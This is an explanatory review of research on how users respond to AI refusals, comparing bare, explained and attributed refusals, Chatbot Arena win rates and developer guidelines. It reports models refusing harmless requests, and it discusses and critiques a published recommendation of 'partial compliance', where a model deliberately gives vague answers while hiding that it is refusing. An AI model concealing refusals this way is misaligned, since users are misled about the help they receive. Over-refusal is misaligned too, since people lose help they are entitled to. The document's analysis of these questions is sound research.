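# How users respond when AI systems explain or dispute their own restrictions: the empirical evidence

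## What can an AI system say about a restriction it follows?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude decline some requests because of restrictions that come from several sources. The company that develops a model trains it to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions on making a weapon, and may also run separate filters that block text before it reaches the user. A business that builds a product on the model can add its own rules through the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user usually never sees.

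When a restriction applies, an AI system usually still replies to the user. It can decline without explanation, or it can give a reason, name whoever made the rule, or say that it disagrees with the rule while following it. Researchers in human-computer interaction have begun to study how these choices affect users' satisfaction, their trust in the system afterwards, and whether they try to get the content anyway.

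### Four replies to one request

Suppose a supermarket runs a shopping assistant on its website, and an adult customer asks it which wine goes with roast chicken. The request is legal and harmless, but the supermarket has told the assistant in its system prompt not to recommend alcohol.

The shortest reply to a customer who asks for a wine suggestion is "I can't help with that." This is a *bare refusal*, which gives no reason and offers no alternative.

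"I don't recommend alcohol, because some people who use this service are under the legal drinking age" is an *explained refusal*. It adds a claim about why the rule exists. The customer can assess that claim and may well think it's a poor reason to turn away an adult.

An *attributed restriction* adds a claim about who made the rule: "The supermarket has told me not to recommend alcohol." It gives no reason, so the customer knows where to complain but not what the rule is for.

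In a *disputed restriction* the assistant follows the rule and disowns it: "I'm not allowed to recommend alcohol here. I think that's too strict for a question about dinner, but I'll keep to it." The added claim is about whether the system endorses the rule. (Whether a language model can hold an opinion at all is a separate question. Users respond to the wording either way.)

A reply can make any one of these claims alone or all of them at once. They will often appear together, since it is awkward to disown a rule without hinting that someone else wrote it. If an experiment finds that customers prefer the under-age explanation to no explanation, that doesn't show how they would react if the assistant named the supermarket as the source of the rule, which might redirect their annoyance or look like buck-passing. Similarly, a result about attribution wouldn't show how users respond to disagreement.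 An assistant that calls its own rule too strict could seem candid, and it could also make users feel that rewording the question is acceptable. These are guesses, and there appears to be no experiment that tests a disputed restriction directly.

Theories of human refusal do give some reason to expect differences. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. Researchers in that field treat a refusal as a threat to "face", the self-image a person claims in front of others, because it rejects what the requester expected and blocks what they were about to do. The explanation affects who gets the blame. Speakers who plead inability take the blame themselves, those who cite an outside constraint shift it to an authority, and those who call the request wrong put it on the person who asked.

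An assistant can also follow a restriction without mentioning it. If a customer asks about the wine, the assistant might say that light, acidic drinks suit roast chicken, but not name a bottle. This is *partial compliance*, in which the reply gives general information but leaves out the actionable part without saying so. The customer may never realise that the assistant was following a rule.

### "Can't" because of a rule, or for lack of data

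An AI system that says "I can't help with that" may be making a *policy refusal*, because a rule or ethical judgement forbids the answer, or an *inability refusal*, because it lacks the knowledge, data or tools to give one. For example, a supermarket's assistant couldn't answer questions about the store's wines if they had never been loaded into the product database. Some studies call the two types "ethical" and "technical" refusals.

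Whether the obstacle is missing data or a rule affects what the customer can usefully do next. Rewording the question won't produce data the system doesn't have, but it might work if the obstacle is a rule, because the model may be able to answer. The stated reason can also be false. Li and colleagues classify inability refusals by the lack of capability that the reply claims, so they would put a reply that blamed missing data to hide a rule in the same category as an honest one.

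Users are poorly placed to work out the real reason for a restriction, partly because the rules change. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social issues and recorded when the models declined. Refusal rates were low, from 1.2% to 3.9% across models, but the text was encyclopedic. The rates also changed without public notice. In August 2025, for instance, GPT-4.1 began refusing Israel-related content substantially more often. A user who received one of those refusals without an explanation could not have known whether it came from a new rule or a technical fault.

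### What researchers measure

*Satisfaction* is how content people are with the reply. Researchers usually measure it with Likert ratings, in which participants read a statement such as "This response was helpful" and mark how much they agree, commonly on a five- or seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers then average the ratings, often over several statements that cover the same idea. Participants may also rate whether a reply was frustrating, useful or appropriate.

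*Trust* covers both stated trust and reliance. Stated trust is what people report on a questionnaire, mostly through Likert items. Reliance is how far they act on what the system tells them, which a researcher might measure by checking whether participants change their own answer after seeing the system's. The two can differ, as when a shopper gives the assistant a low rating for trustworthiness but still buys whatever it suggests.

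A *circumvention attempt* is any effort to get the refused content anyway. The customer might reword the question ("What do people in Burgundy drink with chicken?"), falsely claim to be a member of staff, or ask a different assistant. Researchers can count such attempts in chat logs or ask participants what they would do next. Logs record what users did in the chat, but don't show whether someone who left went elsewhere for the answer. Asking participants about their intentions can capture that switch, though people don't always do what they predict. A customer who rewords a harmless question may only be trying to clear up a misunderstanding, so researchers shouldn't treat every attempt as misuse.

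Many experiments on wording use a *between-subjects* design, in which each participant sees only one, randomly assigned version of the reply. If one group reads a bare refusal and another reads an explained one, a difference between the group averages that is too large to attribute to chance is evidence that the wording caused it. In a *within-subjects* design, every participant rates every version. This requires fewer people, but participants can compare the versions and may work out what the researchers varied. Real users ordinarily see only one refusal, so the between-subjects result is usually closer to their situation.

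### How models word their refusals

Li and colleagues classify model replies in three layers. The first records whether the reply delivers all of the requested output, a recognisable part of it, or none. Their "partial compliance" is broader than the silent omission described above, because a reply that openly declined half the task would also count. For replies that deliver none of the output, the second layer records the stated reason. The third records the wording, including whether the refusal is explicit and whether it comes with an apology, sympathy, criticism of the request or an alternative.

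The researchers gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and the Qwen family, which produced 3,200 prompt–reply pairs. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a test set of unsafe requests, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Two of the researchers coded 100 replies by hand and agreed on the action and the stated reason every time. GPT-5.5 then coded the full set. On the hand-coded sample, it matched the human label for the stated reason in 72 of 77 refusals.

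The models returned a message without the requested output in 77% of cases. The stated reasons in those refusals map only roughly onto the kinds of reply in the supermarket example:

| Stated reason in the taxonomy | Nearest kind of reply | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| The request is harmful, illegal or improper | Explained refusal, with the judgement presented as the model's own | 70% |
| None | Bare refusal, though some of these replies may offer an alternative | 23% |
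| The system's own rules, training or guidelines | Attributed restriction | 6% |
| Lack of capability | Inability refusal | 1% |

Li and colleagues label the first row "ethics-based" and the third "policy-based". In their taxonomy, a system giving a policy-based refusal places responsibility on an outside rule, while one giving an ethics-based refusal implicitly endorses the rule. Both are policy refusals in the wider sense used here, since a rule or ethical judgement forbids the answer. The taxonomy has no category for replies in which the system follows a rule but disagrees with it.

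Inability rarely appears because the researchers chose prompts for their harmfulness, and a model asked to help with a violent crime has a more obvious reason to decline than missing data. The 6% for attribution may also be a poor guide to commercial products, because the prompts tested how the models handled dangerous requests rather than a shop's preferences about wine. A model that declines to suggest a wine pairing has less scope to call the request unethical.

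Older models often refused with stock sentences, while newer ones tend to give reasons. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, and the smaller and larger versions of Llama 3.1 gave none in 77% and 68% of theirs. Most of the newer models mainly gave ethical reasons, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 92% of its refusals. But Claude 3 Opus, the earliest Anthropic model in the sample, already wrote strongly evaluative refusals. The change that OpenAI and Anthropic models share is the loss of apologies, which appeared in more than 90% of refusals by models from early 2024 and in 0–4% by early 2026.

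User studies generally find that people prefer explanations to bare denials, but giving more reasons does not necessarily make people like a refusal better. The supermarket's explanation about under-age users does not blame the customer, whereas an ethics-based refusal tends to tell the user that the request itself was wrong. Li and colleagues found such criticism in around 40% of refusals of requests about suicide and self-harm, the group of topics where it was least common. Many replies softened the refusal with practical help, with 55% offering to help with something else and 39% supplying a safer alternative. The researchers coded only the models' output and did not measure how users reacted.

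### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says it tries to explain its rules to the model and hopes the model will agree with the reasoning. The constitution is more permissive about what Claude explains to users. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude may withhold its reasons for declining if it judges this prudent, but "it should be transparent about the fact that it isn't helping".

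So the constitution lets Claude refuse without giving a reason, but not hide that it is refusing. The same passage rejects deliberately giving a weaker answer while implying that it is the best available. The shopping assistant could therefore decline the wine question without explanation, but it could not present vague remarks about acidic drinks as its best effort. The passage also compares Claude's stance to that of a "conscientious objector", which could mislead here because the objection it describes is to the task. A model disputing the wine restriction would object only to the rule, not to recommending a wine.

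OpenAI's counterpart, the *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), commits the company to giving people "transparency into the important rules and reasons behind our models' behavior" in its own consumer products, including ChatGPT. OpenAI also promises further openness where system messages significantly change that behaviour. It encourages businesses that build on its models to do the same but does not require it, so under this commitment the supermarket would not have to disclose its line about alcohol. The model should be explicit when it cannot fulfil an instruction, subject to a separate rule against revealing privileged information. That guidance directly follows a remark about tasks beyond the model's capabilities, so it covers refusals based on inability more clearly than refusals based on policy.

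OpenAI replaced those versions with a reorganised text on 29 October 2026. The new text groups its guidance around five values, according to the company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists honesty and transparency among them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi compares the old and new texts and reports that the "red-line principles" are unchanged. The 2025 commitment on rules and reasons appeared under that heading, which suggests that it still stands.

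According to thezvi, the update also adds a section on human oversight, under which the model should flag disagreements with decisions. This seems meant to keep the people who supervise a model informed, and it isn't clear that it would cover a remark to a shopper about the wine rule. Both companies caution that their models do not always behave as these documents describe.

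## Do people prefer a refusal that gives a reason?

People rate a refusal higher when it gives a reason, but still far below an answer. In the more detailed of the two main experiments, participants preferred refusals that left something out without saying so over open refusals, with or without a reason.

### An early comparison of four styles

Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) ran two studies of how people perceive chatbots' denials and presented them at CHI, a leading human-computer interaction conference, in *As an AI language model, I cannot*. One study examined denials based on language models' technical limitations, and the other denials based on social policies that restrict their answers.

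Across the two studies, the researchers compared four styles of denial, which they called baseline, factual, diverting and opinionated. The baseline was a bare refusal. Participants found it significantly more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than the other styles. They generally appreciated the diverting style.

This counts against bare refusals, but it is weaker evidence that people prefer to be given a reason. The other styles each added something different to the "no", and Wester and colleagues single out the diverting style, not the factual one. If a diverting denial steers people towards something the system can do, as the name suggests, a customer who can't get a wine recommendation may care less about the reason than about what to do next.

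The opinionated style may be the closest any study has come to a system voicing its own view. The abstract does not specify what the opinion was about, and the reply would dispute the restriction only if the opinion was about the rule rather than the request. Opinions about the request are common in practice. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, analysed the language of chatbots' refusals and found that they tend to start apologetically and then pass moral judgement. Wester and colleagues also list the opinionated style for both of their studies, including the one on technical limitations, where there was no rule to disagree with. So it would be a mistake to count their results as evidence on disputed restrictions.

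### An experiment with five kinds of reply

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) adapted three of these styles and left out the opinionated one. Their bare refusal is "I can't answer that." Their explained refusal adds a reason, typically that the information could enable harm. In the third, redirection, the AI openly declines and then offers related information on a safer topic.

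The researchers also included partial compliance, which they say creates an "illusion of compliance" because the reply contains no sign that the system is refusing. Their example reply to a question about chemistry is that such processes usually involve several reactions at varying temperatures. The fifth type of reply, full compliance, answers the question completely.

GPT-4o wrote all the replies in advance. The researchers told it to vary the wording instead of filling in a template, so the results don't depend on how people react to one particular sentence.

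The researchers built a set of neutral-sounding requests and paired each with two possible motives, one benign and one malicious. For example, someone asking how to light a fire without matches might be a camper learning survival skills or a person planning to burn evidence. GPT-4o drafted the requests and motives, and six people judged each pairing. The researchers kept a request only if at least five of the six agreed on the motive. From the remaining 45 requests, they chose 20 for the experiment, five in each of four categories: dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy.

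Zheng and colleagues recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each participant used four chatbots, one per category, and made two requests to each, one with a benign motive and one with a malicious motive. They read each request and its motive, saw the reply and immediately rated it on seven-point scales, giving 3,840 ratings in total.

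The researchers split participants into two groups. In the first, the chatbots answered every benign request in full and refused every malicious one, while in the second they refused the benign requests and answered the malicious ones. Everyone saw each of the four refusal types once and received full answers to their other four requests. The researchers also rotated which refusal type was paired with which category, so that no type always appeared with an easier subject.

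Many of the requests in the study were innocuous, which affects almost every result. The researchers wanted requests that only the motive behind them could make suspicious. Participants asked how vaccines work, what the benefits of a balanced diet are and which jokes have stood the test of time. Most people would find it odd for an AI to refuse any of these, whatever reason it gave.

### How much does a reason help?

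Zheng and colleagues used regression to compare the average rating of each refusal with the average for full compliance. A coefficient of −2 for satisfaction means that participants rated that refusal two points lower on average on the seven-point scale. The first row below gives the average rating for full compliance, and the other rows give the difference from it.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Willingness to use again | Transparency | Helpfulness | Ethical appropriateness | Frustration |
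|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance (average) | 5.52 | 5.49 | 5.35 | 5.38 | 5.96 | 2.30 |
| Bare refusal | −3.45 | −2.98 | −2.63 | −3.68 | −2.36 | +2.85 |
| Explained refusal | −2.68 | −2.19 | −1.10 | −3.08 | −1.45 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −2.25 | −1.77 | −2.79 | −1.71 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −1.21 | −0.94 | −1.42 | −0.62 | +1.11 |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant. Explained refusals did better than unexplained ones on all six measures, which agrees with Wester and colleagues' finding that people dislike denials without a reason.

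The benefit of giving a reason varies a lot between measures. Average satisfaction rose from about 2.1 for a bare refusal to 2.8 for an explained one, both well below the middle of the scale. A reason closed only 22% of the gap between a bare refusal and a full answer on satisfaction, 27% on willingness to use the chatbot again, and 19% on frustration. It closed 58% of the gap on transparency, which participants judged by how open the chatbot seemed about its decision on what to disclose.

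This pattern makes sense if people want both an explanation and an answer from a reply. A reason tells them why the system declined, which is much of what the transparency question measures. But it doesn't give them the answer they came for, so they remain frustrated and nearly as dissatisfied as before.

The experiment might also understate the effect of a good reason. Declining to describe a balanced diet is hard to justify convincingly, and a reply that mentions possible harm implies that the person asking might have bad intentions. Zheng and colleagues did not vary the quality of the reasons, so their result averages over reasons that participants may often have found weak.

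Participants also had half of their requests refused, a far higher share than most people would encounter in ordinary use. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that reasons made refusals more satisfying when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent.

Redirection did less well than Wester and colleagues' praise for the diverting style would suggest. Participants found it about as satisfying as an explained refusal and slightly more helpful, but clearly less transparent. An alternative may appeal less when the original question was already safe, since someone who asks how vaccines work could reasonably be puzzled to hear about a "safer" topic instead.

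### Did it matter why people were asking?

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the form of a reply matters much more than the user's motive, based partly on an analysis of which other ratings best predict satisfaction. How well the reply matched expectations had an effect size of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the effect of motive was indistinguishable from zero. The 0.73 is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants rated the match and their satisfaction at the same time, and people who are unhappy with a reply are likely to mark it down on both questions. The coefficients in the table above are better evidence that form matters, since the researchers chose which reply each person saw.

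The paper also reports that people with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals than people with benign ones, but its coefficients indicate the opposite.

The claim rests on a second regression, which has a term for each refusal type, a term for a malicious motive and an "interaction" term for each combination of the two. The interaction terms for satisfaction are all negative, which Zheng and colleagues interpret as a worse reaction from malicious users. But the regression also includes a term for "misaligned" replies, meaning refusals of benign requests and full answers to malicious ones. Among refusals, that term's penalty applies only when the request is benign. The interaction terms therefore can't be interpreted on their own, and only the totals of all the terms can safely be compared.

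For a bare refusal, the satisfaction coefficients add up as follows, relative to a full answer to a benign request:

- With a benign motive, the refusal term is −3.14 and the misalignment term is −0.80, which gives −3.94.
- With a malicious motive, the refusal term is −3.14, the motive term is +0.47 and the interaction term is −0.61, which gives −3.28.

The same sums for all four refusals are:

| Reply | Benign motive | Malicious motive |
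|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | −3.94 | −3.28 |
| Explained refusal | −3.16 | −2.54 |
| Redirection | −3.01 | −2.80 |
| Partial compliance | −1.56 | −1.58 |

Averaging these totals over the two motives reproduces the simpler regression's coefficients to within rounding. The totals suggest that participants with benign motives were about 0.6 points more dissatisfied with a refusal, explained or not, than those with malicious motives, and that motive made no difference to satisfaction with partial compliance. Frustration and willingness to use the chatbot again follow much the same pattern. Results for helpfulness are mixed, because participants with malicious motives found partial compliance less helpful than those with benign motives did.

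Unsurprisingly, people resent a refusal more when they have done nothing to deserve it. The estimates are rough because the totals come without significance tests and participants were playing roles with different motives. Votes on Chatbot Arena, by contrast, come from people comparing models' replies to their own requests.

Zheng and colleagues worry more about a related finding. People preferred full answers even when their own motive was malicious, and by the same calculation they judged those answers more *ethically appropriate* than any of the refusals. The researchers take this as a sign that a model's behaviour shapes what people think it ought to do. A simpler explanation is that an accurate account of how vaccines work is harmless even when the person asking plans to lie about them. Participants might have judged differently if the full answers had contained anything dangerous.

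### The best-liked refusal hides the restriction

Partial compliance did better than the other three refusals on every measure. Compared with a bare refusal, it cut the drop in satisfaction from 3.45 points to 1.41, and the drop in willingness to use the chatbot again from 2.98 to 1.21. Zheng and colleagues therefore claim that it reduces negative perceptions by more than half.

Participants rated partial compliance slightly more transparent than a refusal with a reason (0.94 points below full compliance, against 1.10). This is surprising because partial compliance is the only one of the four types of refusal that conceals the refusal, so the explained refusal should have scored much higher. The difference is small, though, and the published coefficients compare each type of refusal with full compliance, not with the other types.

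The wording of the question probably explains much of this. Participants rated whether the reply *seemed* transparent about what to disclose, which they could judge only from the text on the screen. A fluent, friendly paragraph of general information doesn't look like a decision to withhold something, so a reply can get a higher transparency rating by better hiding that it left something out.

The result also depends on the user's motive. With benign motives, transparency dropped by 0.95 points for partial compliance and 1.50 for an explained refusal. With malicious motives, the drop was larger for partial compliance (1.09) than for an explained refusal (0.87). (These figures come from the same kind of addition as before.) Perhaps a warning about harm makes sense to someone who is pretending to plan some but baffles someone with an innocent request. If so, explanations are least convincing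 to users with benign motives, whom a developer would most want to reassure.

Participants noticed that partial compliance fell short of a full answer. They rated it 1.34 points less compliant, compared with 3.39 points less for an explained refusal and 4.18 for a bare one. They were not asked whether they thought the chatbot had held something back on purpose, and they could equally have concluded that the chatbot wasn't very good. Half of the replies they saw were full answers from the same set of chatbots, which gave them a basis for comparison that a customer who asks the shopping assistant a single question doesn't have.

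### The case for partial compliance

Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as a general approach to refusals, mainly because a system usually can't tell whether someone asking about fire-lighting is a camper or an arsonist. An outright refusal insults the camper, while a full answer may help the arsonist. A general reply gives the camper some information but withholds the operational detail from both. Participants rated such replies similarly whatever their motive, so a developer wouldn't need to detect intent correctly to avoid annoying people.

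They also connect it to ordinary politeness. People who don't want to grant a request often give a vague or incomplete reply instead of a flat "no", to protect the relationship. The researchers think a chatbot that does the same respects the user's autonomy and avoids patronising them, while keeping to its safety limits.

Zheng and colleagues gave nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, the 45 requests from their own set and 440 from CASE-Bench, a collection of requests that look harmful but become harmless in context. The models rarely used partial compliance, and used it less often than the other kinds of refusal. The GPT-4 models tended to give bare refusals, and Claude tended to redirect. Newer models have since replaced all nine, so these results are a poor guide to how current products behave.

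Zheng and colleagues think training is partly responsible. Developers often train a chatbot to produce replies that score well with a *reward model*, a separate model that scores possible replies. The researchers had five reward models and GPT-4o score all five types of reply. Partial compliance often came last among the refusals, while several models ranked bare refusals first when the motive was malicious. A chatbot trained on such scores would tend to avoid partial compliance, the type of refusal that people in the experiment liked best.

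They treat this gap as a flaw in the reward models, which assumes that user ratings are the right standard. A reward model that gives a deliberately vague answer a lower score could be responding to something that participants had no way of seeing.

### The objection from candour

For partial compliance, Zheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to write replies that appear cooperative but are deliberately vague. Participants rated these replies above bare refusals, but such replies can mislead people. Anthropic's constitution for Claude would allow a bare refusal but not this form of partial compliance, because Claude must be open about declining.

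Politeness only partly justifies a vague refusal. When a friend replies vaguely to an invitation, both people usually understand that the answer is no. A chatbot's user may not read a vague answer that way, because chatbots also give vague answers when they lack information. Partial compliance makes a refusal based on policy look like an inability or a poor answer.

That causes practical problems. In one of Zheng and colleagues' scenarios, a science teacher wants experiments with household chemicals that are safe for a middle-school class. If the chatbot replies with general remarks about reactions, the teacher may conclude that it knows nothing more useful and give up. If it says it is holding back details for safety reasons, the teacher can explain what the experiments are for or look for a published lesson plan instead.

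Users often get more help when they explain that their purpose is harmless. Astrobobo's *LLMs Withhold Help When They Misread Intent, Not Lack Knowledge* (2026) summarises CarryOnBench, a later test from a team that again includes Zheng. The 14 models tested met between 10.5% and 37.6% of users' legitimate information needs in their first reply to a request that seemed harmful. When the user stated a harmless purpose at the start, the range rose to 25.1–72.1%. Thirteen of the models also became more helpful when the user clarified the purpose later in the conversation. The test measured models rather than people, but it suggests that users miss out on help if they don't realise there is anything to clarify.

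An open refusal can also be dishonest. *LLM Guardrails Should Have Better Customer Service Tuning*, a forum post about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, calls their replies "at times deliberately deceptive" and likens their tone to a credit card company's rejection. A false reason can mislead people just as silence can. But a false reason can be replaced with the true one, whereas partial compliance, as Zheng and colleagues define it, depends on giving no reason.

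How serious the conflict is depends on why participants liked partial compliance, and the experiment can't settle that. Partial compliance differs from an explained refusal in two ways: it provides some information on the topic, and it omits the "no". People may have liked it only for the information. The closest test is redirection, which openly declines but still offers something. Participants rated it 1.33 points lower on satisfaction, but the comparison isn't fair because redirection offers information on a different topic.

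The missing condition is a partial answer in which the system tells the user that it is partial. For example, the shopping assistant could say that light, acidic drinks go well with roast chicken, and add that the shop doesn't let it recommend a particular wine. If people liked this as much as the version that doesn't mention the restriction, developers could have most of the benefit without misleading anyone. If they liked it much less, part of the appeal of partial compliance would come from people not knowing they had been refused, and a high satisfaction score would be a poor reason to use it.

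## Does it matter which reason the system gives?

Users seem to dislike a refusal more when it is based on a rule than when the system lacks the means to answer. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, found this pattern in nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare AI models. The votes don't show that the reason caused the difference, because the two kinds of refusal followed different kinds of requests.

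### How the votes arise

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, reads replies from two models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Pasch started with 57,477 of these comparisons and kept the 49,938 in which the visitor had sent only one prompt, so each vote reflects the models' first replies and not a later attempt to persuade a model to change its answer.

That left almost 100,000 replies, far too many to sort by hand. Pasch searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", which picked out about 6,700 comparisons, and labelled both replies in 1,750 of them. Pasch then trained and tested RoBERTa, a language model often used to classify text, on those 3,500 replies. RoBERTa's labels were correct for 88% of the replies held out from training, and Pasch used it to sort the whole collection.

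Pasch used five labels: ordinary replies, policy refusals, inability refusals, and two kinds of "disclaimer", in which the model raises an ethical concern or a technical limit but still attempts the task. In one ethical disclaimer, the model says it doesn't encourage gambling and then supplies the betting formulas.

The paper doesn't name the models, but it first appeared in January 2025, so they date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models word their refusals differently.

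### Win rates and ties

Policy refusals won half as often as inability refusals, and both did much worse than ordinary replies:

| Reply | Number | Win | Loss | Tie | Win rate without ties | Win rate against ordinary replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | 52% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 53% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 43% | 25% |
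| Inability refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 26% | 13% |
| Policy refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 14% | 4% |

(The "without ties" column is a calculation from the rounded win and loss rates.)

Voters could declare a tie, which lowers the win rates. If they always had to pick a winner, the average reply would win half the time. With ties allowed, ordinary replies won only 36% of the time, so 36% is the right benchmark for the 8% and the 16%. Policy refusals won 8% of their comparisons, tied 41% and lost 51%.

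Refusals probably tied so often because in many cases both models refused. A refusal is also much more likely to win against another refusal than against an answer, so the last column counts only comparisons with an ordinary reply. Policy refusals won 4% of those and inability refusals 13%, so the gap between them was proportionally wider when the other model had answered.

Pasch also ran a regression that adjusted for the competing models, the opponent's type of reply, and the length of both replies. A policy refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37.5 percentage points compared with an ordinary reply, and an inability refusal lowered it by 21.4 points. The difference between the two is statistically significant.

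### Some "ethical" refusals give no reason

Pasch labelled a refusal as ethical whenever the reply cited ethical grounds, but a refusal could also get that label without giving a reason, so these figures are not strictly a comparison between two stated reasons. RoBERTa's input included the start of the prompt as well as the reply, so the label could reflect what the user had asked. Pasch's example of an ethical refusal gives no reason, replying to a user who wants to know how to hack a computer with "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request." The example of a technical refusal tells a user who asked for the gold price that the model has no access to real-time data.

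If these examples are typical, many of the policy refusals gave no reason, while most of the inability refusals did. Part of the gap between them would then be the familiar penalty for refusing without an explanation. The age of the models makes this more likely, since older models more often refused without giving a reason. Pasch didn't record whether each refusal included an explanation, but suggests that later work do so.

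The ethical label is also broad, covering both replies that cite the developer's rules and replies that call the request harmful or illegal. Li and colleagues count these separately, but the Arena figures combine them, and users might react quite differently to the two.

### Longer refusals and more sensitive requests

Among policy refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate 9 points higher. That standard deviation was probably calculated across all replies, most of which are full answers, so it would be an unusually large change in length for a refusal. Adding a sentence of explanation would therefore probably gain much less than 9 points.

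For inability refusals, the same increase in length was associated with a statistically insignificant gain of 2.6 points. Both estimates have a standard error of about 3 points, so the true effects could be the same, although Pasch concludes that length helps only when the refusal is ethical.

The paper also measured how close each refusal was in meaning to the prompt, as a sign of whether it addressed what the user had asked. Refusals closer to the prompt won slightly more often. An increase of one standard deviation in closeness was associated with a win rate 1.6 points higher for policy refusals and 2.5 points higher for inability refusals.

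Pasch suggests that developers avoid stock refusals and offer context, reasons or alternatives. That may be good advice, but the finding that longer refusals win more often doesn't show which of the three matters. Under the labelling rules, a reply that declines to discuss illegal drugs and then offers information about legal substitutes still counts as a refusal, so longer refusals may do better because they contain more help. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found a similar pattern in whether users sent another message. With one version of GPT-4 Turbo, terse refusals cut the share who did so by 16.6 percentage points and long ones by 9.6, but that comparison doesn't separate explanation from extra help either.

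Pasch tested whether people accept refusals more readily on sensitive topics by running the prompts behind the policy refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as violence, hate and advice on crime. The tool flagged only 30% of them. Many of the unflagged prompts were harmless or ambiguous, such as requests for jokes or for ways to cheat in a video game. Refusals won 11% of the time when the tool had flagged the prompt and 7% when it hadn't.

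Refusals lost less often on flagged prompts than on unflagged ones (43% against 55%) and tied more often (45% against 38%). This could be because people respect a refusal when the request is plainly dangerous, or because the other model was also more likely to refuse flagged prompts. When both models refuse, voters have no answer to prefer, which would raise both wins and ties and reduce losses. Comparing only cases where the other model gave an ordinary reply would help to settle this, but the paper gives the figures for flagged and unflagged prompts only across all opponents.

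The results for individual topics are even less reliable. Refusals won 17% of the time on prompts flagged as hate, which is about seven wins out of 41. The published results for sexual and violent prompts are identical in every column (5% wins, 57% losses and 38% ties), although one group has 42 prompts and the other 234. The two categories for illegal activity also match exactly. These matches look more like a copying error than a coincidence of rounding.

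### Would the same request give the same result?

Differences in the requests could explain much of the gap between policy and inability refusals. Inability refusals often follow requests that no model could fulfill, such as asking a system with no internet connection for today's gold price, while policy refusals often follow requests that a model could easily fulfill, such as writing a rude joke.

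Voters compare admissions of inability and policy refusals with different kinds of answers. If one model admits that it can't look up the gold price and the other states a figure, the figure may be out of date or invented, and a voter who notices might well prefer the admission. If one model declines to tell the joke and the other tells it, the voter gets what they asked for. Policy refusals could therefore lose more often even if nobody objected to the reason.

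Arena voters also see a second model's reply, which ordinary users don't. When that model answers, voters know that the request was answerable and that another developer allows it, so the refusing model's rule may look more arbitrary. The customer who asks the supermarket's assistant about wine sees only the refusal, and may assume that every such assistant has the same restriction. Because Arena voters compare two replies, a vote for the other model shows that they preferred its reply, not that the refusal made them angry.

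Still, models also compete this way outside the Arena, because people can switch between them. *User preferences for large language model refusals* reports that proprietary models give better answers but refuse more often than open-source ones, and that this lets weaker open-source models compete for risky requests. The Arena vote may be a fair guide to what people choose when they see both replies, but a poorer guide to how they feel about a single refusal.

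Kireyev criticises Pasch for making no causal adjustment. Pasch's regressions do adjust for the competing models and some features of the replies, but not for the prompt's subject or author. *RAW* shows how much these omissions can matter by comparing cases in which the same model refused one prompt and answered a nearly identical one. Such cases occur because model outputs are partly random.

For one older model, Koala-13b, users were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message after a refusal than after an answer. Once Kireyev adjusted for the prompts, the gap shrank to 3 points and was no longer statistically significant. Users who sent risky prompts were less likely to continue whatever the model replied. The adjustment made far less difference for early versions of GPT-4, so we can't assume that it would remove most of the Arena penalty. *RAW* also groups all refusals together,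 so it can't show how the adjustment would affect the gap between refusals that cite policy and those that cite inability.

### Does a policy reason judge the user or show care?

Pasch sets out two opposing predictions about policy refusals. The first is that users will react worse to them than to refusals based on inability. It draws on research showing that people apply social rules to computers that talk. On this view, a chatbot that calls a request inappropriate is judging the user's intentions, which seems rude from an assistant and somewhat out of place from software. Saying "I don't have access to live prices" implies no judgment of the user. People also expect machines to have technical limits, so an inability refusal surprises them less.

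The other prediction is that users will respect a policy refusal. It suggests that the developer has thought about harm and built the system to act responsibly, which could make the system seem more trustworthy. An inability refusal would only make the system seem less competent.

The language of refusals gives some support to the idea that they judge the user. Zappavigna studied the "tenor" of a collection of chatbot refusals, meaning the relationship that the wording sets up between speaker and listener. The study used *appraisal*, linguists' framework for describing how a text expresses approval and disapproval. The refusals open with an apology, which puts the chatbot in a humble position, but then repeatedly evaluate behaviour as proper or improper. The chatbots tell users what is "important" and what is "not appropriate", giving them advice on values instead of the help they asked for.

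Even a caring remark can carry this kind of judgement. Li and colleagues describe how Claude Sonnet 3.7 replied to someone who asked how to paralyse a person with a knife. The model declined and encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts about harming others. The researchers coded this as sympathy, but point out that such remarks treat the request as a sign of illness. A novelist researching a fight scene might find the suggestion more insulting than a plain "no".

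Neither study measured how anyone felt about the wording. Zappavigna analysed only texts, and a reader may skim past a moral remark or agree with it. The analysis shows that refusals contain something people could resent, but not whether they do.

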